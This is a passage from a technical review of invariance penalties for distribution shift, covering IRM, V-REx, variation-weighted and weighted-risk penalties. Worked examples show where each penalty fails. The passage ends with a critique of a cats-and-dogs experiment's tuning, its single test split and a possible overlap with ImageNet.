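| Method | American Tower | Simon Property Group |
|---|---|---|
| Invariance-guided regularisation | 0.131 | 0.048 |
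| PCMCI+ | 0.051 | −0.057 |
| Causal Dantzig | −0.150 | −0.006 |
| Anchor regression/lasso | −0.199 | −0.018 |
| DRIG | −0.553 | −0.201 |

Only the variation-weighted penalty had a positive average for both companies. Its gain over the lasso is the most relevant comparison, because the lasso also shrinks coefficients but ignores the environments. The results cover only two companies and one period. The 100 runs reused the same days, so the spread between them does not measure how much the results would vary in other years.

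For the second task, the researchers condensed daily weather records into 60 regional series. They predicted selected series from the previous seven days of all 60, which gave 420 features, and did this separately for air temperature, solar radiation, surface pressure and sea-level pressure. They trained on 1950 and 2000 as separate environments, used 2010 to choose the settings, and tested on 2020. The new method had the lowest squared error in all four cases, but its errors were only 2.5% to 3.9% below those of the lasso. These gaps are smaller than the standard deviation between runs. For air temperature, for example, the new method's error was 3.78 (standard deviation 0.33) and the lasso's was 3.92 (standard deviation 0.32).

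The search over sets made little difference in either task. For American Tower, the worst-period R² was 0.135 with k = 1, 0.131 with k = 2 and 0.129 with k = 3. The simplest version would have been enough for these data. The settings were chosen using data from a different period than the training data, and someone with a single unlabelled mixture would not have such data.

### The three-feature example again

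The same idea can use the cluster weights of Casteels and Hellinckx. Let vⱼ be the variance of feature j's weight across the clusters, and minimise

L(w) + γ Σⱼ vⱼwⱼ²

The paper does not include this squared version, which amounts to L2 regularisation with a separate strength for each feature, λⱼ = γvⱼ. In the earlier example with features A, B and C, it divides each pooled weight by 1 + 2γvⱼ. The table uses γ = 1.5 and the earlier settings for the other penalties. Its last two columns give the scores for the two positive examples from new subpopulations, one where B points the wrong way and one where both B and C do.

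| | A | B | C | Score, B reversed | Score, B and C reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance across clusters | 0 | 2.67 | 1.17 | | |
| Pooled fit | 1 | 1.2 | 2.3 | −0.2 | −2.5 |
| L2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.15 | −0.1 | −1.25 |
| Non-i.i.d. penalty | 1 | 0.6 | 1.9 | +0.4 | −1.5 |
| Variation-weighted penalty | 1 | 0.133 | 0.511 | +0.87 | +0.36 |

Only the variation-weighted penalty classifies both examples correctly, for any γ above about 0.84. It also separates the stable feature A from feature D (cluster weights 2, 6 and −5), reducing D's weight from 1 to 0.016. The non-i.i.d. penalty treats A and D alike.

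The drawback is that useful features lose most of their influence if their effects vary. C has a positive weight in every cluster, yet the penalty removes 78% of its pooled weight. Suppose a new example has A = −1, B = 0 and C = 1, and resembles cluster 1, where C has a weight of 3. Its true score is +2. The pooled fit, L2 and the non-i.i.d. penalty all give it a positive score, but the variation-weighted penalty gives it −0.49.

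Squaring makes this drawback worse for strong features. A feature with weights of 8, 10 and 12 has the same variance as B, so the penalty also divides its pooled weight by nine, from 9 to 1. A penalty on absolute values, with the standard deviation in place of the variance, would subtract the same amount from both features. At γ = 0.73, it would reduce B's weight to zero and the strong feature's weight to 7.8.

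Two problems described earlier also affect the variance of the cluster weights. Sampling noise inflates it, and one unstable effect can make the weight of a cause vary. Guerre and Wang's variance estimate would correct for the noise. Measuring variation in small sets, as Gu and colleagues do, makes an unstable effect less likely to distort the result for a cause.

### What carries over to classifiers

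Gu and colleagues prove their results for linear regression. Their worst-case argument also works for logistic regression, although they do not extend it themselves. The cross-entropy loss of an example with score s is log(1 + exp(s)) − ys, so the label y appears only in the product ys. If the distribution of the inputs and the class frequencies stay fixed, and the average of xⱼy can change by at most γw(j), the expected loss can rise by at most γ Σⱼ w(j)|wⱼ|. The penalised loss is therefore an upper bound on the expected loss under such a shift.

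The guarantee of finding the causes doesn't extend to logistic regression in the same way. In logistic regression, unlike in linear regression, leaving out an independent cause can change the weight of another cause, as in the earlier example with a missing feature. Weights fitted one feature at a time can therefore vary between environments even when the causes are independent.

*Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) proves that linear classification requires much stronger restrictions on the shift than linear regression does. It also shows that, even with such restrictions, invariance alone can fail when the invariant features contain all the information about the label, as they do in many common tasks.

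For example, suppose an animal's shape x₁ is 1 for every cow and −1 for every camel, and the background x₂ is also 1 or −1. The score 2x₁ + x₂ then has the correct sign for every image in every environment, no matter how the background correlates with the species, so comparing error rates between environments would not reveal that the classifier uses the background. But a cow with a background value of −3 would get a negative score. A variation-weighted penalty could still shrink the weight of x₂ if the background's relation to the label differed between the environments. Ahuja and colleagues instead combine invariance with an information bottleneck, which limits how much information the classifier's features can carry, and prove that this helps with key failures of this kind.

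## Penalising differences in gradients or losses

Penalties on cluster weights depend on separate fits, which can be noisy or have no finite solution. Other penalties instead apply one shared classifier to every group and compare the groups' losses, the gradients of those losses, or the predictions. With fixed features, penalising the full gradients is equivalent to another weighted penalty that pulls the shared classifier's weights towards the cluster weights. Penalties on losses work differently and can fail when some groups are harder to classify than others.

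### Invariant risk minimisation

Let R_e be the average loss in environment e, Φ a network that turns inputs into features, and w a classifier that uses those features. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) solves this problem:

minimise Σ_e R_e(w∘Φ), where w must be the best classifier on Φ in every environment

Features that include the background of an animal photograph violate the constraint if the best weight for the background differs between environments.

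The constraint is hard to enforce because every change to the features changes the best classifier in each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues first considered replacing it with a penalty on ‖w − w_e‖², where w_e is the best classifier for environment e. This is the penalty of Casteels and Hellinckx, except that here the network learns the features at the same time.

They rejected it because of an example in which X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂. Suppose the network leaves X₁ unchanged and multiplies X₂ by c, and w = (1, 0), so the classifier uses only X₁, the cause. The following values come from their formulas, with a variance of 10 for both X₁ and the noise in Y.

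| c | Squared distance between w and w_e | Squared gradient of the loss at w |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.65 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 83 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 8,265 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

As the network suppresses X₂, the separate fit gives it a larger weight to compensate. The distance penalty therefore grows until X₂ disappears completely, which works against removing it. Casteels and Hellinckx avoid this problem because their features are fixed. The gradient penalty, by contrast, falls smoothly to zero as X₂ is suppressed.

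The practical version, IRMv1, treats Φ(x) as the final score and multiplies it by a factor k:

minimise Σ_e [R_e(Φ) + λ · (dR_e(kΦ)/dk at k = 1)²]

The derivative is zero if scaling all the scores slightly up or down would not lower the environment's loss. EIIL uses the same derivative to form its groups.

On the coloured digits, where the relation between colour and label is reversed in the test data, IRMv1 had a test accuracy of 66.9% and ordinary training 17.1%. The best possible accuracy without colour is 75%. However, *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) points out that Arjovsky and colleagues used test accuracy to choose the settings for IRMv1 but chose those for ordinary training arbitrarily.

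### From gradients to weights

The link between gradients and cluster weights follows from a short derivation, which is an addition to these papers. Suppose the features are fixed, and let H_c be the curvature of cluster c's loss, now a matrix of second derivatives. The gradient is zero at the cluster's own optimum w_c, so near that point

∇L_c(w) ≈ H_c(w − w_c)

and therefore

Σ_c ‖∇L_c(w)‖² ≈ Σ_c ‖H_c(w − w_c)‖²

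For squared error, both are exact, so a penalty on the squared gradients is a curvature-weighted form of the non-i.i.d. penalty. For a single weight it is Σ_c h_c²(w − w_c)², which pulls w towards the weighted average Σ_c h_c²w_c / Σ_c h_c². As before, the spread of the cluster weights only adds a constant. If every cluster has the same curvature, the weighted average becomes the plain average of the cluster weights.

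If the curvatures differ, the penalty can strengthen unstable features. In the earlier example with features A, B and C and curvatures of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, the pooled fit is (1, 1.2, 2.3) and the centre is (1, 1.78, 2.78), so the penalty increases the weights of both unstable features. Using the average loss per example removes the effect of cluster size, but not other differences in curvature.

The gradient form has two practical advantages. It is defined even when a cluster is perfectly separable and w_c is not finite. It also has little influence on features with low curvature, where the non-i.i.d. penalty relies most on noisy cluster weights.

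For a linear classifier, IRMv1 uses only w·∇R_c(w) rather than the full gradient, so a feature with a weight of zero contributes nothing. The classifier can therefore drop a spurious feature without a penalty, even if that feature would still help to predict the label. A penalty on the full gradient would penalise the omission. However, IRMv1 imposes only one condition per group, so with 2,048 weights and five clusters, the penalty is generally zero on a set of about 2,043 dimensions.

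*Multi-environment Invariance Learning with Missing Data* (2026) builds on a stricter penalty that Fan and colleagues introduced in 2024. Their penalty checks the gradient separately for each feature, so errors on different features can't cancel. The 2026 paper corrects the penalty for bias when some labels are missing and a model has filled them in.

### V-REx

Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, penalise differences in the losses themselves. Their method, V-REx, minimises

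Σ_e R_e + β · Var(R_e)

where the variance is taken over the training environments. They assume that the test data may differ in the same way as the training environments, but more strongly. On the coloured digits, a classifier that uses colour has different error rates in the two training environments and a much higher one in the test data, while a classifier that uses shape has the same error rate in all three. Equal losses in training therefore suggest that the loss will not rise if the shift continues in the same direction.

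In a linear model, equal losses provably identify the true causal weights if the environments include three different interventions on every feature. With 2,048 features, this would require 6,144 interventions. The theorem also assumes that the label is equally hard to predict in every environment once its causes are known.

The earlier regression example, where the label's effect has strength 0.5 in one environment and 2 in the other, shows how the penalties differ. The table below is a new calculation that uses half the squared error as the loss. The penalties omit λ and β, and the gradient columns are sums over both environments.

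| Solution | Weights of cause and effect | Average loss | Full gradient | IRMv1 | V-REx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled fit | 0.667, 0.267 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.009 | 0.004 |
| Cause only | 1, 0 | 0.25 | 1.06 | 0 | 0 |
| Effect only | 0, 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.02 |

The full-gradient penalty is lowest for the pooled fit, because the omitted effect still correlates with the error of the cause-only solution. IRMv1 can't distinguish the cause from the effect, because both solutions have zero penalty and the same average loss. The V-REx objective is lower for the cause-only solution, because that solution has the same loss in both environments.

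On the coloured digits, V-REx reached 68.7% with the settings Arjovsky and colleagues had selected for IRMv1, so this result also benefits from tuning on the test set. Krueger and colleagues then made three harder versions of the dataset, in which the mix of classes, digits or shades of colour also differed between environments, and V-REx did better than IRMv1 on all three. To check that poor settings did not explain IRMv1's lower accuracy, they tried 340 random combinations of settings at each level of imbalance. With strong imbalance, no combination raised IRMv1 above chance. V-REx exceeded chance in only 4.4%, 23.7% and 2.0% of its trials on the three versions, so it also depended heavily on the settings. On standard benchmarks, without tuning on the test set, V-REx did about as well as ordinary training.

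### Predictive group invariance

Ahmed, Bengio and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic generalisation with group invariant predictions*, compare predictions instead of losses. They infer two groups with EIIL's splitting step and add the penalty

λ Σ_y KL(p̄₁(y) ‖ p̄₂(y))

Here p̄_g(y) is the list of the network's predicted class probabilities, averaged over the examples of class y in group g. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) is zero when two distributions are identical. If a network relies on the background, it will predict "cow" with more confidence for cows on grass than for cows on sand, and the penalty will be positive. Comparing examples of the same class makes the penalty less sensitive to differences in class proportions between groups.

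In experiments on three artificial datasets, this penalty often did better than the alternatives under shift. It also improved on ordinary training when Ahmed and colleagues chose the settings without using shifted data.

Accuracy on their digit data depended heavily on the training examples that broke the usual pattern. Each digit had its own colour in 80% of the training images, and in the test set every digit had the usual colour of a different one. Accuracy was 38.7% when the other 20% of training images had colours unrelated to any digit, and 97.6% when they had the usual colours of other digits. A penalty can do little if no training example combines one digit with another's usual colour.

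### How IRM can choose a spurious feature

Kamath and colleagues reduce the coloured digits to two features that represent shape and colour, each equal to 1 or −1. Shape disagrees with the label 10% of the time everywhere. Colour disagrees with it 20% of the time in one training environment, 25% in the other and 90% in the test data. The table gives half the squared error. Linear IRM allows only a scale factor on top of the features, and IRMv1 approaches linear IRM as λ grows.

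| Method | First environment | Second environment | Test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM with any classifier on top | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Linear IRM | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

Linear IRM relies on colour even more than ordinary training does. Its output has a magnitude of 0.956 when shape and colour agree and 0.294 when they disagree. In the first environment, the best values would be 0.946 and 0.385. The output is therefore too large when they agree and too small when they disagree, and these errors cancel in the derivative with respect to the scale factor. The same happens in the second environment. Adding environments does not help if colour disagrees with the label less than 28% of the time in each.

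In this example, all three predictors choose the class that shape suggests, so they have the same accuracy and differ only in confidence. When Kamath and colleagues trained networks on digits with these percentages, IRMv1 and ordinary training gave about the same test loss.

More generally, IRM can fail when there are too few environments. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) studies normally distributed features. Some have the same distribution within each class in every environment, while others, called environmental features, have class averages that change between environments. When the observed inputs are a linear mixture of these features, IRM finds the best invariant classifier if and only if there are more environments than environmental features.

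A small example, not in the paper, shows why. Two environmental features each have variance 1, and their averages for the positive class are (1, 0.5) in one environment and (0.5, 1) in the other. The averages for the negative class have the opposite signs. The logistic regression weights are (2, 1) in the first environment and (1, 2) in the second, so both features are unstable. But their sum has a weight of 1.5 in both environments, so IRM treats it as invariant.

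If there is also a truly invariant feature with averages of 1 and −1 and variance 1, it classifies 84.1% of examples correctly on its own, compared with 85.6% for the sum of the environmental features. In a test environment where both environmental features average −1 for the positive class, the sum's accuracy falls to 7.9%. A third training environment with averages of (1, 1) would have revealed the problem, because the sum would need a weight of 2 there. A variation-weighted penalty would shrink the weights on both environmental features even with two training environments, because it treats each feature separately.

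By this count, five environments are enough only if there are at most four environmental features. Five clusters of photographs are therefore unlikely to be enough when each photograph is described by 2,048 features.

Rosenfeld and colleagues also consider networks that can learn any nonlinear features. They construct a classifier that uses only invariant features near the training data but all features elsewhere. Its IRM penalty becomes exponentially small as the number of environmental features grows, yet on sufficiently different test data it behaves like a classifier produced by ordinary training. The same construction works for penalties such as V-REx. They prove that such a classifier exists and has a low penalty, but not that training will find it.

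### Groups of unequal difficulty

Even the best invariant classifier can have different losses in different groups. For example, if clear photographs have an unavoidable error rate of 2% and blurred ones 32%, the classifier will have a higher error rate in a cluster with a larger proportion of blurred photographs.

| | Clear photographs | Blurred photographs | Unavoidable error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
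| Cluster 1 | 90% | 10% | 5% |
| Cluster 2 | 40% | 60% | 20% |

The relation between photograph and label is the same in both clusters, so a classifier with error rates of 5% and 20% is already ideal, but V-REx still penalises the difference. Since the error on blurred photographs cannot fall, the only way to equalise the clusters is to misclassify more clear photographs. Exact equality would require an error rate of 32% on every kind of photograph. If the loss is simply the error rate and β = 100, the best compromise has error rates of 22.6% and 27.8%. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that V-REx does not distinguish a poor fit from unavoidable noise.

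IRMv1 does not have this problem, because a classifier that predicts the correct probabilities has a zero derivative in both clusters. Predictive group invariance does, because the same classifier's average probability for the true class is 0.92 in cluster 1 and 0.72 in cluster 2, which makes the penalty positive.

V-REx can also choose the wrong feature. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) works through a linear model with one cause and one effect of the label. If only the noise in the label differs between environments, the best solution with equal losses uses the effect and ignores the cause. The same happens in Arjovsky and colleagues' example, where the variances of the cause and of the label noise are both 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. Predicting the label from its cause gives mean squared errors of 10 and 20, while using the effect as the prediction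 gives an error of 1 in both.

*Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) analyses a related failure with two contexts, one of which has reliable labels. Penalising the difference in loss can make the model perform worse in the reliable context. The paper proposes treating the loss in that context as a fixed target, so that the penalty acts only on the other context. In the example with photographs, this would remove the incentive to misclassify clear ones. But it requires knowing which group should serve as the target, and the penalty would still reward spurious features that lower the loss on blurred photographs.

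### Weighted risk invariance

Wong, Gleason and colleagues (2024), in *Weighted Risk Invariance*, correct for unequal difficulty by weighting the examples before comparing losses. If x_inv stands for the invariant features and p₁ and p₂ are their densities in two environments, the condition is

E₁[p₂(x_inv) · loss] = E₂[p₁(x_inv) · loss]

Each example counts in proportion to how common its invariant features are in the other environment. In the example above, a clear photograph in cluster 1 gets a weight of 0.4 and a blurred one 0.6. In cluster 2, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1. The weighted error of the ideal classifier is then

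- cluster 1: 0.9 · 0.4 · 2% + 0.1 · 0.6 · 32% = 2.64%
- cluster 2: 0.4 · 0.9 · 2% + 0.6 · 0.1 · 32% = 2.64%

The ideal classifier therefore has a penalty of zero. Wong and colleagues prove that any classifier that ignores the spurious features satisfies the condition. For linear regression, they also prove the converse if there are more environments than spurious features and the weighted environments are varied enough.

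The weights are difficult to compute because they depend on the invariant features, which the method is supposed to find. The practical algorithm alternates between estimating the density of these features and training the classifier. It outperformed widely used baselines on simulated data, coloured digits and standard image benchmarks when the distribution of the invariant features differed between environments. The learned densities also indicated when an example's invariant features were rare in training.

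The method needs environments that overlap. If cluster 1 contained only clear photographs and cluster 2 only blurred ones, every weight would be zero and any classifier would satisfy the condition. K-means clusters are prone to this problem because k-means separates dissimilar inputs. The clusters may still overlap in the invariant features if they differ mainly in something else, such as the background.

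### The strength of the penalty

A stronger penalty does not necessarily bring the classifier closer to an invariant one. *From Objectives to What Models Learn* (2026) analyses a model with a single weight b, where the loss in environment e is

L_e − c_e b + ½q_e b²

L_e is the loss without the feature, and c_e measures how well the feature predicts the label. For small b, the IRMv1 penalty is approximately b² times the average of c_e², so it at first penalises every predictive feature, even one whose c_e is the same in every environment. If c_e and q_e are 1 in all environments, the penalty is (b² − b)², which is zero at both b = 0 and the correct weight, b = 1, and peaks in between. A large λ can therefore keep a network that starts with small weights from learning a stable feature.

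For V-REx, the corresponding term is Var(c_e) · b² if the L_e are equal, which is zero for a stable feature. If the L_e differ, the penalty also contains −2Cov(L_e, c_e) · b. This term rewards using a feature that is most predictive where the loss is highest, whether or not the feature is spurious.

Sampling noise also limits how strong the penalty can be. Kamath and colleagues take three environments in which shape disagrees with the label 25% of the time and linear IRM works correctly. To imitate finite samples, they then change the rates to 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1% and make similarly small changes for colour. No useful predictor is now exactly invariant, and linear IRM returns zero for every input. IRMv1 with a moderate λ can tolerate such differences, but Kamath and colleagues know of no principled way to choose λ.

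Results from text classification show that too large a λ can reduce accuracy on shifted data. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), actors' names correlate with the label in the training texts. Raising λ from 10 to 100 reduced a measure of the classifier's sensitivity to the names from 0.146 to 0.049, but also lowered accuracy on shifted data from 74.5% to 70.4%. At the highest λ, the names still affected predictions for positive texts, but in the opposite direction.

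## The cats-and-dogs comparison with L2

Casteels and Hellinckx tested their penalty in one experiment, on photographs of cats and dogs. On test data distributed differently from the training data, the classifier with the non-i.i.d. penalty had an AUC of 0.817, compared with 0.785 for the L2 classifier. But they chose the strength of the non-i.i.d. penalty using shifted data and that of L2 using unshifted data. The classifiers therefore differ in both the penalty and the data used to tune it, and the experiment can't show which difference produced the gain.

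### Photographs, features and test set

The dogs come from Stanford Dogs, a set of 20,580 photographs spread roughly evenly over 120 breeds. The cats come from a collection of about 125,000 photographs on Kaggle. Casteels and Hellinckx removed the images labelled as domestic cats and kept a random quarter of the rest, which left 22,844 photographs and made the two classes similar in size. The cat collection covers its 67 breeds very unevenly and its breed labels are unreliable, so they grouped photographs with k-means instead of by breed name.

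The researchers resized every photograph and cropped it to the central 224 × 224 pixels before passing it through ResNet-50. They clustered each class separately and paired the clusters by number, which gave five pairs.

| Pair | Cats | Dogs | Share of dogs | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,875 | 3,145 | 45% | test |
| 2 | 6,022 | 5,394 | 47% | training |
| 3 | 5,042 | 4,319 | 46% | training |
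| 4 | 5,928 | 3,672 | 38% | training |
| 5 | 1,977 | 4,050 | 67% | training |

The first pair, with 7,020 photographs, became the test set, and the other 36,404 photographs became the training set. Casteels and Hellinckx computed the principal components from the training set. They also ran k-means on it again, with five clusters per class, to get the clusters for the penalty.

The L2 classifier ranked 21.5% of the test set's dog-cat pairs in the wrong order, while the classifier with the non-i.i.d. penalty misranked 18.3%, about 15% fewer. The ROC curve of the classifier with the non-i.i.d. penalty was also above the L2 classifier's throughout, so the advantage did not depend on one choice of threshold.

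### Different tuning for each penalty

Casteels and Hellinckx chose λ by random cross-validation and α by leaving out one cluster at a time. In both cases, they kept the value with the highest AUC on the held-out data.

The validation AUC was higher for L2. The paper notes that this was expected, because a random part of the training set resembles the rest and a cluster does not. For a fair comparison, it evaluates both classifiers on the same test set, but λ and α still come from different procedures.

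A different λ, possibly a larger one, may work better on an unfamiliar cluster than the λ chosen on random parts, because stronger regularisation makes the classifier rely less on weak correlations that may exist only in the training data. Leaving out whole clusters can find such a value, and it closely resembles the final test because the same clustering procedure produced the validation clusters and the test set. The non-i.i.d. penalty had the advantage of being tuned this way, while L2 did not.

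Separating the two influences requires four results, of which the paper reports two.

| Test AUC | Random cross-validation | Leaving out one cluster at a time |
|---|---|---|
| L2 | 0.785 | not reported |
| Non-i.i.d. penalty | not reported | 0.817 |

Call the missing L2 result A. The gain is then the sum of two parts:

0.817 − 0.785 = (0.817 − A) + (A − 0.785)

The first part is the effect of the penalty when both classifiers are tuned on left-out clusters, and the second is the effect of the tuning method on L2. If A were 0.810, tuning would account for 0.025 of the 0.032. If A were 0.780, the penalty would add 0.037, more than the paper claims. The other missing result would show whether the penalty also helps when it is tuned on random parts of the data.

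It would also be possible to use both penalties at once and tune them together. By the same algebra that reduces the non-i.i.d. penalty to a pull towards the average cluster weights w̄, the sum of the two penalties is

λ‖w‖² + αK‖w − w̄‖² = (λ + αK)‖w − m·w̄‖² + constant, where m = αK/(λ + αK)

Setting m = 0 gives L2, and setting m = 1 gives the non-i.i.d. penalty. If choosing m by leaving out clusters gave a value close to zero, the cluster weights would be adding little to ordinary shrinkage. The paper does not include this combined version.

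### How much the tuning method can matter

In an ecological study, the tuning method alone changed the AUC by up to 0.032. Schratz, Muenchow and colleagues (2018), in *Performance evaluation and hyperparameter tuning of statistical and machine-learning models*, predicted which of 926 pine trees in the Basque Country had a fungal disease. They used k-means on the trees' locations to form five regions, trained on four and tested on the fifth. Within the training regions, they chose each model's settings either by random cross-validation or by leaving out regions formed in the same way. The table gives the AUC in the test regions, averaged over 100 repetitions.

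| Model | Random tuning | Tuning on left-out regions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 0.563 | 0.650 | +0.087 |
| Random forest | 0.698 | 0.699 | +0.001 |
| Boosted trees | 0.699 | 0.671 | −0.028 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.657 | 0.624 | −0.033 |

For three of the four models, the difference is about as large as the gain on cats and dogs, or larger. For two of them, tuning on shifted data gave worse results, so L2 might have done worse on the cats and dogs with the same tuning as its rival. However, none of the four models is a logistic regression with L2, and ecological data with 11 predictors differ greatly from image features.

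The closest evidence for L2 itself comes from Ellenbach, Boulesteix and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Outcome Prediction Across Data Sources Through Robust Parameter Tuning*. They predicted patients' sex from the activity of 2,500 genes, using 15 datasets from different sources. For each of the 210 ordered pairs of datasets, they trained a classifier on the first dataset and chose its settings either by cross-validation within that dataset or by its AUC on the second. They then measured the AUC on the other 13 datasets combined.

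Tuning on the second dataset was clearly better with the lasso, but with L2 the two ways of tuning showed no noteworthy difference. If the cats-and-dogs data behaved like the gene data, the missing L2 result would be close to 0.785 and most of the improvement would be due to the penalty. But L2 generally did badly on new datasets in that study, which left little room for a difference. The second dataset was also only one more source, with its own peculiarities, whereas Casteels and Hellinckx averaged over five left-out clusters.

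Ellenbach and colleagues also tried a stronger penalty than cross-validation recommended, without using a second dataset. For some methods, this worked about as well as external tuning or better. It worked worse for L2 because the classifiers used too little of the information in the training data, so increasing λ alone does not replace measuring performance on shifted data.

Ellenbach and colleagues also found that the AUC was much higher on the dataset used for tuning than on the other 13, even when they tuned and measured on different patients. They conclude that the settings had adapted to that source. Part of the gap may instead arise because patients from 13 sources are harder to rank on a common scale than patients from one. If their conclusion is right, an α chosen on k-means clusters may suit a k-means test set better than it would suit photographs from a new website.

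### Guidance on validation with clusters

The later paper *Evaluating machine learning models in non-standard settings* (Hornung, Nalenz and colleagues, 2023) recommends leaving out whole clusters when the model will be used on clusters absent from the training data. If the new data will contain unfamiliar feature values or combinations of values, it recommends forming the parts by clustering the features, as Casteels and Hellinckx did for α. The principle is that the data left out should resemble the data on which the model will be used. Hornung and colleagues apply it to tuning as well as to measuring errors, so by this standard λ should also have been chosen on left-out clusters.

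Hornung and colleagues offer weaker support for tuning under shift than for measuring errors under shift. They cite the gene study as evidence that external tuning often gives better models, which is true of the lasso but not of L2. They also report that the tree study found only minor differences for most models.

Their own simulation, which concerns the measurement of errors, used data from a linear model whose intercept and first slope could vary between clusters. When all the features varied freely within clusters, random cross-validation underestimated the error on new clusters only slightly with 10 clusters, and not noticeably with 50. The underestimate was often much larger when one feature was constant within each cluster. Clusters from k-means are closer to the second case, because the algorithm groups photographs with similar features.

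Qiu, Lake and colleagues (2024), in *Fast leave-one-cluster-out cross-validation using clustered Network Information Criterion (NICc)*, give a formula that shows where the underestimate comes from. It approximates the loss on left-out clusters without refitting the model:

−2 · (log-likelihood) + 2 Σ_c g_c · J⁻¹g_c

Here g_c is the sum of the gradients of the examples in cluster c at the pooled fit, and J is the curvature of the total loss. The version for independent data uses each example's gradient separately. Suppose a model has one weight and all 100 examples in a cluster have a gradient of 0.1. Squaring the gradients and then adding them, as for independent data, gives 1, while adding them before squaring gives 100. The expected loss on new clusters is therefore high when the pooled fit makes the same kind of error throughout a cluster.

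Apart from the factor J⁻¹, the second term is the penalty on squared cluster gradients discussed earlier, so the formula links that penalty to performance on unseen clusters. Qiu and colleagues designed the formula for data with many clusters, such as thousands of patients, where leaving out each one in turn takes too long. It applies to fits without a regularisation term, so it can't choose λ or α directly. With five clusters this hardly matters, because leaving out each cluster in turn takes only five fits per value of λ. The R package *RobustPrediction* (CRAN, 2024) supports a similar comparison, with both internal and external tuning for L2.

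### Missing controls

Even with both penalties tuned the same way, a gain would not show that stable correlations caused it. Several more classifiers would help find the reason.

The simplest baseline is the average of the five cluster classifiers, which the method approaches as α grows. If the average alone reached 0.817, the final fit to all the training data would add nothing. If it did much worse, the gain would depend on an intermediate α.

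The pooled fit at α = 0 is a useful control. It has no regularisation, because the non-i.i.d. penalty replaces L2. With 2,048 features, some of the benefit of raising α could therefore come from protection against overfitting, which L2 also provides.

Another control would replace the clusters in the penalty with random groups of the same sizes, while still using the k-means clusters to choose α. If the AUC stayed at 0.817, the subpopulations would not be the reason for the gain. Teney and colleagues ran such a control for their weight-variance penalty, and random groups hardly changed the accuracy on shifted questions. The result is harder to predict for the non-i.i.d. penalty, because the cluster fits are separate and a small group can have very large weights.

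The pairing of dog clusters with cat clusters is arbitrary, so it would also be worth repeating the experiment with other pairings. If the AUC varied substantially between pairings, the 0.817 would partly reflect luck.

### How the selection of the test set can reverse a correlation

The shift between the training and test data may be more than covariate shift, because Casteels and Hellinckx selected the test cats and the test dogs separately. This selection can create a correlation in the training data and reverse it in the test data, even if the full dataset has no such correlation.

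Suppose that half of the cat photographs and half of the dog photographs show an indoor scene, so the background is uninformative. Suppose also that cat cluster 1 contains only indoor photographs and dog cluster 1 only outdoor ones. With the paper's cluster sizes, the counts are:

| | Indoor cats | Indoor dogs | Share of dogs indoors | Outdoor cats | Outdoor dogs | Share of dogs outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
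| All photographs | 11,422 | 10,290 | 47% | 11,422 | 10,290 | 47% |
| Training set | 7,547 | 10,290 | 58% | 11,422 | 7,145 | 38% |
| Test set | 3,875 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 3,145 | 100% |

Removing the test photographs leaves a training set in which indoor scenes are associated with dogs, but every indoor photograph in the test set shows a cat. A classifier that uses the background will therefore rank many test photographs wrongly. If dog cluster 1 had also been indoor, the background would have been the same throughout the test set and could not have changed the AUC.

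Real clusters are less pure than this, and the paper doesn't describe the backgrounds in each cluster. But a reversal of this kind may be one reason why both AUCs are low for a task that people find easy. It also makes the difference in tuning more important. Leaving out a pair of training clusters can produce the same kind of reversal, so validation may have favoured values of α that protect against an effect of the clustering procedure. The random cross-validation used to tune L2 could not have selected for this protection.

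The share of dogs in the first five pairs, which ranges from 38% to 67%, also depends on the numbering. Other pairings of the same clusters would give shares from 34% to 73%. These differences probably matter less than the reversal, because class proportions mainly affect the bias term. The paper gives no shares for the second set of clusters, which the penalty uses.

The paper also doesn't specify whether the weights of a left-out cluster stay in the penalty during validation. Keeping them could favour too large an α, as explained earlier, but it could not have directly inflated the AUC of 0.817, because the test photographs were not used in validation. If anything, a badly chosen α would have made the method look worse than it is.

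### One split and no error bars

The result comes from a single choice of test set and clusters. Casteels and Hellinckx acknowledge this and leave a more thorough analysis with other test sets and clusters to future work. They claim only that better performance than L2 is possible.

The test set is large enough that the gain of 0.032 would probably remain with other photographs from the same two clusters. A standard approximation gives each AUC a standard error of about 0.005, and the difference between them a standard error of at most 0.008 (less if the two classifiers tend to make the same mistakes, which is likely). The gain is more than four times the standard error of the difference. These estimates, which are not in the paper, treat the photographs as independent and both classifiers as fixed.

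Five cat clusters and five dog clusters allow 25 test sets, but the paper reports only one, so it does not show how the methods compare on the others. A new random start for k-means could also change the clusters. *Random projections and Kernelised Leave One Cluster Out Cross-Validation* (2022) warns of this problem in materials science, where researchers use the same kind of validation. Results also depend on the features used for clustering, and can be hard to reproduce unless the researchers publish the clusters. Casteels and Hellinckx published the sizes of the first set of clusters but not a list of the photographs in each.

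A better experiment would use each pair as the test set in turn, repeat this with several random starts and numberings, and report the difference in accuracy between the penalties each time. The spread of these differences would need careful interpretation, because any two training sets would share most of their photographs. Five wins out of five would therefore be weaker evidence than five independent wins.

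The paper appeared in October 2020 and seems to have no well-known replication. Casteels and Hellinckx do not appear to have published the further tests they proposed, although a lesser-known follow-up may exist.

### Dogs from ImageNet, cats from Kaggle

Another problem is that the network may have been trained on some or all of the dog photographs in the experiment, including those in the test set. Khosla, Jayadevaprakash and colleagues (2011) state in *Novel Dataset for Fine-Grained Image Categorization* that they downloaded the Stanford Dogs images from ImageNet. Casteels and Hellinckx do not say which images their copy of ResNet-50 was trained on, but the usual choice is a part of ImageNet with 1,000 classes, many of them dog breeds. Neither paper gives enough detail to work out the overlap.

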